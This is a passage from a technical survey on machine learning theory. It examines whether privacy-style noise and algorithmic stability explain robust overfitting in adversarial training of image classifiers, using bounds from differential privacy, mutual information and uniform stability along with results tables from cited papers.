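Two other bounds lie in between. He, Fu and colleagues (2020) proved one in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*. It equals $1-e^{-\epsilon_{DP}}$ for errors between 0 and 1 when $\delta_{DP}=0$. The other, by Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou, is based on how much information the model carries about its training set and equals $\epsilon_{DP}$. The table gives the largest gap each bound allows at $\delta_{DP}=0$. A gap in accuracy cannot exceed 1, so any value of 1 or more is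 uninformative.

| $\epsilon_{DP}$ | Kulynych and colleagues | He and colleagues | Steinke and Zakynthinou | Simple conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 6.39 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 8.00 | 2,980 |

Even the tight bound is weak at the privacy levels researchers usually choose. Adversarial training without noise had a robust generalization gap of about 30 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Guaranteeing a smaller gap requires an $\epsilon_{DP}$ below 0.62, and guaranteeing a gap under 10 points requires one of at most 0.20. The private image classifiers with good accuracy under attack had values of 2 and 8, where the bound on the gap is at least 76 points.

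Private models generalise far better in practice than these figures guarantee. Some of the evidence comes from membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training set. Kulynych and colleagues note that the accuracy of such attacks is equivalent to distributional generalization. For example, an attacker could guess "member" whenever the network withstands PGD on an image. If the robust generalization gap is 30 points and half the images are members, this rule is right 65% of the time. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) tested four standard membership attacks on private CIFAR-10 models with $\epsilon_{DP}$ from 0.1 to 8. None did much better than random guessing, even at 8, where the theory allows an almost perfect attack. However, those four attacks do not measure robustness to altered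 images, so a robust gap could still exist.

Kulynych and colleagues demonstrate this more directly with photographs of blond men, a rare group in CelebA. These are accuracies on that group without early stopping or any other regularisation.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 42% |
| Ordinary, rare groups sampled more often | 100% | 38% |
| Private | 41% | 29% |
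| Private, rare groups sampled more often | 96% | 85% |

Private training alone cut the gap from 57 points to 12. The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, but a difference of more than 40 points is well beyond chance. Private training also lowered test accuracy, but sampling rare groups more often then raised accuracy on both the training and the test images, which it had failed to do without privacy. Kulynych and colleagues hoped adversarial training would work the same way, with the attack making the network robust on the training images and the noise extending that robustness to new ones.

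### Gradient noise without clipping

Without clipping, gradient noise has no privacy guarantee. Clipping alone would not restore a useful one at $\sigma = 0.0005$, the noise level with the best result. Suppose that every example's gradient has length at most 1 and that a batch has 128 examples. Replacing one example can then move the average gradient by $2/128 \approx 0.016$, which is 31 times $\sigma$. If Gaussian noise hides a shift of length $s$, the probabilities of an outcome with and without the shift can differ by up to

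$$\beta = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here $\beta$ is practically 1. An observer who saw the weights before and after the update, and knew the other images in the batch, could tell which of the two examples the batch contained.

The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees the weights after every step. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) points out that real attackers usually see only the final model. Robust accuracy also depends only on the final model, and noise from the other steps helps to hide the replaced example. If the gradients did not depend on the current weights, the noise from the 390 steps of an epoch would add up to a standard deviation of 0.0099 in any one direction. By this rough calculation, $\beta$ would be 0.57 after one epoch and 0.99 after ten,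 because the example's effect builds up faster than the noise. In a real network, the replaced example also changes all later gradients, which can enlarge its effect further.

However, total-variation stability may be a stricter condition than necessary, because it must hold for every possible replacement, whereas the proof of Theorem 2.5 needs it only on average over random examples. Typical images may have gradients much shorter than 1. With a length of 0.1, the same rough calculation gives $\beta = 0.20$ after ten epochs, which is less than the 30-point gap without noise. Kulynych and colleagues suggest using stability measures for individual examples to tighten their theory. To apply that idea here, researchers would need to measure individual gradients throughout an adversarial training run.

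Kulynych and colleagues call gradient noise a heuristic inspired by differential privacy. In their CelebA experiments, a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty or shorter training also narrowed the gap in worst-group accuracy, without noise or differential privacy. The narrower robust gap on CIFAR-10 fits the privacy argument but does not prove it, because other regularisers could produce a similar drop.

### Information-theoretic bounds

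Another line of theory applies to noisy training directly, without a privacy guarantee. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, treated each update as a message about the training data sent through a noisy channel. If noise keeps the total amount of information small, the weights cannot depend heavily on the particular training set. An earlier theorem by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky makes the link to generalization:

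$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\, I(S;W)}.$$

Here the gap is the difference between expected and training loss, averaged over datasets and training runs. $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the training set $S$ and the final weights $W$. The constant $R$ describes the spread of the loss and is 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error under attack.

Suppose that the update direction never exceeds length $G$ and that step $t$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s_t$ to each of the $d$ weights. Each step then reveals only a limited amount of information, and Pensia and colleagues add up these limits:

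$$I(S;W) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\alpha_t^2 G^2}{d\, s_t^2}\right).$$

The sum is valid only if the choice of training examples does not depend on the current weights. Ordinary random batches meet this condition. The update itself may be any bounded function of the current weights and the batch, so the result also covers gradients at adversarial examples. With gradient noise, $s_t = \alpha_t\sigma$ and the learning rate cancels. Since $\log(1+x)\le x$, this leads to

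$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{R\,G}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.0005$, gradients of length at most 1, 50,000 training images and the 390 steps of one epoch, the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.0005}\sqrt{\frac{390}{50{,}000}} \approx 88.$$

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is already uninformative after one epoch, and after 200 epochs it is about 1,250. For a network with 11 million weights, keeping the logarithm only lowers the one-epoch bound from 88 to 82.

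The result is loose because the information limit behind it allows the weights to carry about 960 million bits about the training set after one epoch. The raw pixels of all 50,000 images take up only 1,230 million bits, and eleven million weights stored as 32-bit numbers can hold at most 352 million. Using that storage limit in Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives a bound of 49, which is tighter than the one based on the noise.

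A useful bound would need far more noise. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points after one epoch would require $\sigma = 0.44$, which is 44 times the largest value in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and that value already lowered robust test accuracy. Pensia and colleagues get small bounds for Langevin-style training in which the learning rate shrinks as $1/t$ and each update adds noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to the weights. With $G=1$ and 78,000 steps, their formula gives a gap below one percentage point. However, this is equivalent to adding noise to the gradient with a standard deviation per weight of 1 at the first step and almost 280 at the last.

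*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits Pensia and colleagues with starting this line of work and says later work has mainly tightened the bounds for Langevin-style training and derived new ones for SGD. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) compares updates that differ in a single example, which brings the method closer to the stability argument. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) derives bounds that hold with high probability, not just on average.

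The most relevant improvement for neural networks is to replace the worst-case gradient length with a typical one, and *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (2022) describes several results of this kind. If an average length could replace $G$ in the formula above, it would have to be below 0.011 for the one-epoch bound to fall below 1. Added noise makes such bounds easier to prove, but *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to SGD without it.

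### Is adversarial training already private?

He and colleagues made a bolder claim, that adversarial training is differentially private even without added noise. Their starting point is a measure that they call robustified intensity. At step $t$ it is

$$I_t = \frac{\text{largest gradient length in adversarial training}}{\text{largest gradient length in ordinary training}},$$

and it is usually above 1. They treat the randomness from batch sampling as Laplace noise of scale $b$ around the full gradient. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Under this assumption, step $t$ has the privacy parameter

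$$\epsilon_t = \frac{2 G_t I_t}{n b},$$

where $G_t$ is the largest gradient length in ordinary training. Over $T$ steps the total grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

The argument depends mostly on this assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. He and colleagues plotted histograms of ten million noise values each and found them close to a Laplace distribution, but the values came from ordinary training, not adversarial training. The shape of a histogram also cannot show that the noise hides individual examples. If we ignore the attack's random start, a dataset allows only finitely many batches and therefore finitely many gradients. A batch that contains the replaced image generally has a gradient that the original dataset could not have produced, so an observer who saw it could tell the two datasets apart. Laplace noise drawn independently of the data would prevent this, but the randomness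 of batch sampling does not.

He and colleagues state that the guarantee improves with more data at a rate of $\sqrt{\log n}/n$, but this treats the number of steps, $T$, as fixed. Researchers usually fix the number of epochs instead, so $T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the rate slows to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, other things being equal.

The formula is more useful as a guide to how much noise adversarial training would need. If adversarial training doubles the largest gradient, the noise must also double to keep the same $\epsilon_t$. Experiments are consistent with single examples having more influence in adversarial training. He and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and found that the accuracy of membership inference attacks and the gap between training and test accuracy both rose with robustified intensity. *Trustworthy AI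 Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites similar results by Song and colleagues, who tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that every one made membership inference easier. These are correlations, though, and a larger attack radius changes much about training besides the length of the gradients.

### The cost of combining privacy with adversarial examples

Full private adversarial training would satisfy the premises of the argument, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that the extra altered copies of each image drastically increase training time and memory, and that each copy may use up part of the privacy budget. Private training also has to replace batch normalisation, a standard component of a ResNet-18, with a different kind of normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each image's features using the other images in the batch, so no image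 has a gradient of its own to clip.

Accuracy suffers most at strict privacy levels, where the guarantee on the gap would start to be useful. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) tested private training with adversarial examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. At $\epsilon_{DP}=0.2$, the value needed to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, the accuracy of earlier private methods dropped significantly. The paper's own method, StoBatch, did better and improved on DP-SGD by an average of 62%, partly because DP-SGD performed so badly.

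The extra loss of accuracy need not contradict the privacy argument, which concerns only the gap between training and test loss. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* bounds the test loss itself, and the privacy-noise term in its bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The bound is only an upper limit, so its growth does not prove that the actual loss grows.

At looser privacy levels, the learning rate can matter more than privacy. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* compared private training at $\epsilon_{DP}=2$ with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using eight learning rates for each. Neither kind of training used adversarial examples, and the test attack was 20-step PGD with radius 2/255. The table shows the learning rates with the highest robust accuracy and with the highest clean accuracy.

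| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Robust accuracy | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | Robust accuracy | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 55.9% |

When the learning rate for each model was chosen for robustness, the private model's clean accuracy was 4.8 points lower than the ordinary model's, and its robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Choosing the learning rate for clean accuracy instead lowered the private model's robust accuracy by 54 points. Comparing private and ordinary models at a single learning rate can therefore easily mislead.

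The same paper attributes the robustness of private models to clipping. It analyses a linear classifier for two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. In ordinary training, the harder class has larger gradients and pushes the decision boundary towards the position with the best clean accuracy. Clipping gradients to a short length gives every example equal influence, so the boundary can settle where it withstands attacks better. The analysis sets the noise to zero because noise adds variance to the gradient but leaves its average unchanged. In the paper's experiments, models trained with clipping and no noise were at least about as robust as ordinary ones.

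## The smoothness argument: noise avoids points where the gradient jumps

The privacy argument requires enough noise to hide a single training example, which is far more than adversarial training tolerates. The smoothness argument requires much less. In adversarial training, the gradient can change abruptly between two almost identical sets of weights, so a tiny difference between two training runs can suddenly become large. A little noise on the weights and inputs makes a training step unlikely to land right next to such a jump. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) developed this argument in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* and proved it for several simple models.

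### Uniform stability

Total-variation stability, which the privacy argument uses, limits how much one example can change the probability of any trained model. Uniform stability limits only how much it can change the loss. Let $h(\theta; z)$ be the loss under attack of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, with $\mathcal{A}(S)$ as before for the result of training on $S$. Training is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for every $z$,

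$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[h(\mathcal{A}(S); z) - h(\mathcal{A}(S'); z)\big] \le \gamma,$$

where the average is over the randomness of training.

As in the privacy argument, swapping a training example for a new one shows that the expected gap between test and training loss is then at most $\gamma$. Unlike the total-variation version, this bound also applies to unbounded losses, such as cross-entropy under attack.

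Researchers usually bound $\gamma$ by comparing two training runs that share their initial weights and random numbers but differ in one training example. They track the distance $\Delta_t$ between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the weights, $\gamma$ is at most $L$ times the expected final distance.

Hardt, Recht and Singer carried this out in 2016 for losses that are convex and smooth. A loss is $\kappa$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. With a learning rate $\alpha \le 1/\kappa$, a step on the same example never moves the two runs further apart. They can separate only when the replaced example comes up, and then by at most $2\alpha L$, because each run moves by at most $\alpha L$. If every step draws one example at random, this happens with probability $1/n$,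 so after $T$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \le \frac{2\alpha L T}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{gap} \le \frac{2\alpha L^2 T}{n}.$$

The bound grows with longer training and shrinks with more data.

### How an attack creates jumps

Adversarial training breaks the smoothness condition even when the loss on unaltered inputs satisfies it. Linear regression with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show why. The ordinary loss is $(x\theta - y)^2$. An attacker who may shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ picks the direction that enlarges the error, which gives the loss

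$$\big(|x\theta - y| + \epsilon|\theta|\big)^2.$$

With $x = y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best attack moves the input to 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the weight.

| Weight | Attacked input | Loss under attack | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta < 0$ | 1.5 | $(1.5\theta - 1)^2$ | $3(1.5\theta - 1)$ |
| $0 < \theta < 1$ | 0.5 | $(0.5\theta - 1)^2$ | $0.5\theta - 1$ |
| $\theta > 1$ | 1.5 | $(1.5\theta - 1)^2$ | $3(1.5\theta - 1)$ |

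The loss is continuous, but the gradient jumps from −3 to −1 at $\theta = 0$ and from −0.5 to 1.5 at $\theta = 1$. Both jumps have size 2 and occur where the two attacks are equally good and the attacker switches from one to the other.

If two runs have weights 0.999 and 1.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step moves the first up to 1.049 and the second down to 0.851. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to almost 0.2. On the unattacked loss $(\theta-1)^2$, the same step would reduce the distance to 0.0016.

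The gradient jumps at $\theta = 1$, which is also the minimum of the loss under attack, so gradient descent keeps returning to it. Because the gradient doesn't shrink near the minimum, steps overshoot it by up to 0.05 from the left and 0.15 from the right.

Xing and colleagues identify two general sources of such jumps. When a model fits an example almost perfectly, the loss is nearly flat around the input and the attacker has no preferred direction, as at $\theta = 1$. Other jumps occur at particular weights regardless of the data, as at $\theta = 0$. Perfect fits are more plausibly linked to robust overfitting, because a network fits more of its training examples as training continues.

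### How unstable adversarial training can be

In 2020, Bassily and colleagues had analysed the stability of training on convex losses that are not smooth. Xing and colleagues applied that analysis to adversarial training with an ordinary loss that is smooth and convex. For a constant learning rate, their upper bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T = O\!\left(L\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\alpha T}{n}\right).$$

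They also proved that some losses and attacks reach a distance of this order. Once training has made at least one pass through the data, their lower bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T = \Omega\!\left(\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{\alpha T}{n}\right).$$

The second term in each formula matches the result for smooth losses. The first term is new, and more data does not reduce it. In the 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues, with $n = 50{,}000$ and about 78,000 steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 279 and $T/n$ is 1.56. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 180 times as large as the second.

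The lower bound comes from a dataset in which all examples but one are identical. The weights stay at zero unless training includes the odd example, which moves them slightly away from zero. From then on, the attack targets one weight after another, and each shifts by about $\alpha$. These shifts are at right angles to each other, so $T$ of them add up to a distance of $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. This proves that adversarial training can be much less stable than ordinary training on a smooth loss, but the example is artificial and doesn't show how unstable a typical image classifier is.

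Very small steps would also solve the problem. With $T = n^2$ steps and a learning rate of $n^{-3/2}$, both the stability bound and the optimisation error fall to the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10 that would mean 2.5 billion steps at a learning rate of about 0.00000009, and Xing and colleagues dismiss the option as impractical.

### The noisy algorithm and its guarantees

Their alternative combines weight noise with input noise. Each step of their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

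1. Add Gaussian noise to the current weights $\theta_t$ and to the input.
2. Attack the noisy input, using the noisy weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the noisy weights and the attacked noisy input.
4. Apply this gradient to the original $\theta_t$, without the noise. If the result lies outside a ball of radius $r$, move it back to the ball's surface.

The proofs cover linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss. For linear regression with many weights and an $\ell_2$ attack, the loss is $(|x^\top\theta - y| + \epsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. Its gradient jumps where $\theta = 0$ or where the model fits an example exactly.

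Lemma 1 puts a safety margin $\zeta$ around the points where the gradient jumps. If the noisy weights lie outside the margin, any other weights on the far side of a jump are at least about $\zeta$ away, so the gradient changes by at most $B/\zeta$ times the distance between them, for a constant $B$. The lemma shows that the noise and the margin can both shrink to zero as the dataset grows, with the margin shrinking faster, while the probability $P_{\text{bad}}$ of landing inside the margin also goes to zero. This holds for all weights in the ball at once, but only with high probability over the choice of dataset, so Xing and colleagues replace uniform stability with the weaker hypothesis stability when they turn the result into a bound on the gap.

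Theorem 2 uses the lemma to bound the distance between two runs. If $\alpha \le \zeta/B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T = O\!\left(\Big(\sqrt{P_{\text{bad}}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\alpha\sqrt{T} + \Big(P_{\text{bad}} + \tfrac{1}{n} + \Delta_\epsilon\Big)\alpha T\right).$$

Here $\Delta_\epsilon$ measures how far the attack used in training is from the best possible one. If the attack is exact, $P_{\text{bad}}$ is negligible, and training makes at least one pass through the data, the bound is of order $\alpha T/n$, as for smooth losses.

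Ignoring constants, noise improves the bound only if $P_{\text{bad}}$ is below $1/\sqrt{T}$, because the theorem multiplies $P_{\text{bad}}$ by $\alpha T$, whereas the extra term without noise was only $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. For 78,000 steps, this threshold is 0.36%. The bound on $P_{\text{bad}}$ in the paper's appendix contains a term proportional to the noise, so the noise would have to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the margin and learning rate would have to shrink with it.

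Noise also has a cost, which appears in Theorem 3. Let $R_S$ be the average training loss under attack and $\bar\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t \le T} R_S(\theta_t)\Big] - R_S(\bar\theta) \le \frac{\|\theta_0 - \bar\theta\|^2}{2\alpha T} + \frac{\alpha L^2}{2} + O(L\xi) + O(r\Delta_\epsilon),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the weight noise. The first term falls as training continues, and the second is the usual cost of a fixed learning rate. The term $O(L\xi)$ is the price of noise, and longer training does not remove it.

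The one-weight example shows the same drawback. Weight noise of standard deviation $\xi = 0.1$ moves the weight that minimises the average loss from 1 to about 0.93. The noise-free loss at that weight is 0.287, compared with 0.25 at the true minimum. With $\xi = 0.01$, the weight moves only to 0.993, where the noise-free loss is 0.253, so the increase in loss is roughly proportional to $\xi$.

### Averaging across a jump

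The proof relies on noise to avoid the jumps. Noise also has another useful effect, which the proof doesn't use: averaging the gradient over many noise draws removes the jumps altogether. In the one-weight example, averaging over Gaussian noise turns the jump at $\theta = 1$ into the smooth rise $2\,\Phi((\theta-1)/\xi)$, with $\Phi$ as in the privacy argument. The slope of this rise is at most

$$\frac{2}{\xi\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

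or about 8 at $\xi = 0.1$. The gradient's ordinary slope brings the total to just under 11, so the averaged loss is smooth and the condition $\alpha \le 1/\kappa$ allows learning rates up to about 0.09.

Avoiding the jump is much more demanding at the same noise level. With a margin of 0.01 around the jump, a noisy weight lands inside the margin in up to 8% of steps. Outside the margin, the gradient can still change by about 200 times the distance the weight moves, which limits the learning rate to 0.005. Reducing the share of steps that land inside the margin to 0.8% requires a margin of 0.001 and a learning rate of at most 0.0005.

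Noise makes large separations between runs rare but doesn't prevent them, because each training step uses one noise draw and not the average over many. If the two runs at 0.999 and 1.001 receive the same noise, the jump lies between their noisy weights with a probability of only 0.8%. When it does, the step separates them by about 0.2, as before. Otherwise they stay close together. The expected distance after one step is about 0.003, compared with 0.2 without noise.

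### The simulation

Xing and colleagues tested how noise affects the gradient in a linear regression with ten weights, 1,000 examples and an attack radius of 2. They trained for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, starting from zero weights. At each step, they estimated the gradient's Lipschitz constant by dividing the change in the gradient since the previous step by the change in the weights. The noise level $\xi$ applies to both weights and inputs.

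| Noise $\xi$ | Batch size | Mean estimate | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 178.9 | 323.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 175.0 | 247.9 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 167.7 | 234.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 163.1 | 337.1 |

At a batch size of 100, noise of 0.02 lowered the 99.9% quantile by 28% but the mean by only 6%. This fits the theory that noise mainly prevents rare extreme changes. However, the quantile depends on very few observations, because a run of 500 epochs with ten batches each has 5,000 steps, and only about five of them lie above it.

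The estimate also depends on the learning rate. A step moves the weights by 0.01 times the gradient, so the ratio is 100 times the change in the gradient relative to its previous length. Two unrelated gradients of equal length, at right angles to each other, would give a ratio of 141, and two opposite ones would give 200. All the means in the table lie between these values. Consecutive gradients also come from different batches, whose random differences would produce large ratios even on a smooth loss.

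By the paper's estimates, the simulation does not meet the small-step condition of Theorem 2. A Lipschitz constant of 234 requires a learning rate below 0.0043, less than half the rate in the simulation. Even the mean of 168 would require a rate below 0.006.

The chosen attack radius also makes the jump at zero unusually important. The true weight vector has length 1 and the noise in the targets has variance 4. Moving the weights away from zero in any direction therefore raises the expected loss under attack at an initial rate of at least

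$$2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+4} - 2 \approx 5.1 \quad\text{for } \epsilon = 2.$$

The best robust model in this simulation is thus $\theta = 0$, which predicts zero for every input. Training starts there, at a point where the gradient jumps, and no other weights would do better. For a radius below about 0.56, the best weights would be nonzero, and noise might make less difference.

A further simulation, with radii of 0.2 and 0.4, tested the claim that inaccurate attacks reduce stability. Adding an error to the attack raised the gap between test and training loss from 0.085 to 0.088 at the smaller radius and from 0.063 to 0.068 at the larger one. The standard deviation of the gap across the 100 repetitions was nearly 0.2, so these differences are weak evidence.

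### Does the attack radius matter?

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that the bound for adversarial training without noise doesn't depend on the attack radius. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, which generalises well, yet the bound still contains the large term $L\alpha\sqrt{T}$. In the one-weight example, both jumps have size $4\epsilon$, so a small radius makes the jumps small.

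Their own analysis limits the size of the jumps. Suppose that the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most $L_\theta$ per unit of distance in the weights and by at most $L_z$ per unit of distance in the input. For two sets of weights, the attacker may choose two different altered versions of the same input. Both lie within $\epsilon$ of the original and so within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The gradient of the loss under attack can therefore change by at most

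$$L_\theta\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2L_z\epsilon.$$

Xiao and colleagues call this property approximate smoothness. For convex losses and learning rates up to $1/L_\theta$, a step on a shared example can now separate two runs by up to $2L_z\epsilon$ times the learning rate. A step on the replaced example still adds at most $2L$ times the learning rate, with probability $1/n$. Adding up all the steps gives

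$$\text{gap} \le L\left(2L_z\epsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, this is the bound for ordinary smooth training. For any larger radius, the first term remains no matter how much data is available.

The new bound is tighter than the old one only in some cases, because its extra term grows with $T$, while the old bound's extra term grows with $\sqrt{T}$. After 78,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the new term is smaller only if $2L_z\epsilon$ is less than $L/279$. Both bounds hold under the shared assumptions, so the lower one can be used. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the distance, in which the jump size multiplies $\sqrt{T}$, which leaves a wide gap between their upper and lower bounds.

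Xiao and colleagues use their bound to explain robust overfitting. With a constant learning rate, the optimisation error falls in proportion to $1/T$ towards a fixed level, while the bound on the gap rises in proportion to $T$. Test loss should therefore improve at first and later get worse. The sum of the two bounds is lowest at

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\epsilon + 2L^2/n}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. This agrees with the success of early stopping. They also show that averaging the weights over the whole of training halves the bound on the gap.

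Their experiments partly support this account. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with radii from 2 to 10, presumably in units of 1/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. Wei and colleagues likewise found that robust overfitting increased with the radius up to 8/255, but it was weaker at larger radii. The bound doesn't predict this weakening.

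The timing of robust overfitting is harder to reconcile with the bound. Under the usual schedule of 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, 95% of the total $\sum\alpha_t$ accumulates before the first learning-rate cut. The bound on the gap should therefore grow quickly in the first 100 epochs and hardly at all afterwards. Yet robust test accuracy starts to fall around epoch 100, just as that growth nearly stops. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be far above the true gap, but the theorem doesn't explain when robust overfitting begins.

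### Stability without noise

If jumps are the problem, noise is not the only way to smooth them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, developed a method called Moreau envelope-$\mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ stands for an existing optimiser such as SGD. An initial version from 2022 had the name Smoothed-SGDmax. The method adds a second set of weights $u$ and minimises

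$$R_S(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - u\|^2$$

over both. It first takes several optimiser steps on $\theta$ with $u$ fixed, and then moves $u$ part of the way towards $\theta$.

For a fixed $u$, the penalty makes the problem strongly convex, and replacing one training example moves the best $\theta$ by at most $2L/(n\rho)$. The minimised loss is a smooth function of $u$, and its gradient changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance. In the one-weight example, the gradient rises steadily from −0.5 to 1.5 around the minimum instead of jumping. The minimum stays at 1, whereas Gaussian noise shifted it to 0.93.

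The resulting bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and has no term that depends only on the attack radius. It also holds for non-convex losses that become convex when a large enough quadratic penalty is added, although the learning rate must then decrease over time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still does not cover deep networks.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet against AutoAttack, and took the SGD baseline from earlier work. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

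| Training loss | Extra data | SGD | Moreau envelope with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | No | 50.80 | 51.66 |
| Adversarial loss | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 |

The gain was over 3 points with TRADES but less than 1 point with the standard adversarial loss, and it may have little to do with uniform stability. In the experiments on robust overfitting, the schedule for $u$ made it the plain average of all values of $\theta$ so far. Xiao and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary weight averaging, which lacks their stability guarantee, reaches comparable robust accuracy. When they set $u$ to the latest $\theta$ instead of averaging, the method performed about as well as SGD and did not prevent robust overfitting.

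Noise can also smooth the loss more directly. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proved that whether the gradient jumps depends on the constraint on the attack, and showed that EntropySGD can make the loss under attack smoother. This optimiser uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise, to train on a smoothed version of the loss.

Later theoretical work has mostly refined the bound that depends on the attack radius. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) added the variance of the gradients and the quality of the initial weights, so the bound can differ between datasets, but it keeps the term that more data does not reduce. It also covers only a single pass through the data, and robust overfitting appears much later. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extended the analysis to decentralised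 training and again found that the bound grows with the attack radius and the sum of the learning rates.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used approximate smoothness to compare adversarial training with training on random perturbations. Across 229 models, methods based on random perturbations had smaller generalization errors and higher clean accuracy but resisted attacks less well. Averaging over perturbations avoids the gradient jumps that come from taking the worst one, but an attacker uses the worst one. Xing and colleagues keep the attack in training and add noise around it.

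### From simple models to deep networks

These proofs rely heavily on convexity. When the loss is convex, an ordinary gradient step doesn't move two runs further apart. In a deep network, it can push them apart even where the gradient doesn't jump. Xing and colleagues give a bound for non-convex losses without noise, which requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to $1/t$. The bound is small only if the number of steps is much smaller than the number of examples, which means less than one pass through the data when each step uses one example.

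The contrast between smooth ordinary training and non-smooth adversarial training is also less clear for deep networks. Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so their loss is already non-smooth in ordinary training, where this kind of overfitting is rare. Jumps alone therefore cannot explain robust overfitting. For the smoothness argument to hold, adversarial training would need to have larger or more frequent jumps, or pass closer to them. Xiao and colleagues (2022) defend the smoothness assumption by citing theory in which the loss of very large ReLU networks is nearly smooth. Xing and colleagues replaced the ReLU's gradient with a smoother one in most of their network experiments.

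Even among the simple models, the argument depends on the task. For logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ attack, the gradient jumps only at $\theta = 0$. Training may start near that point, but a useful classifier moves away from it. Noise would therefore help mainly at the beginning of training, whereas robust overfitting appears at the end.

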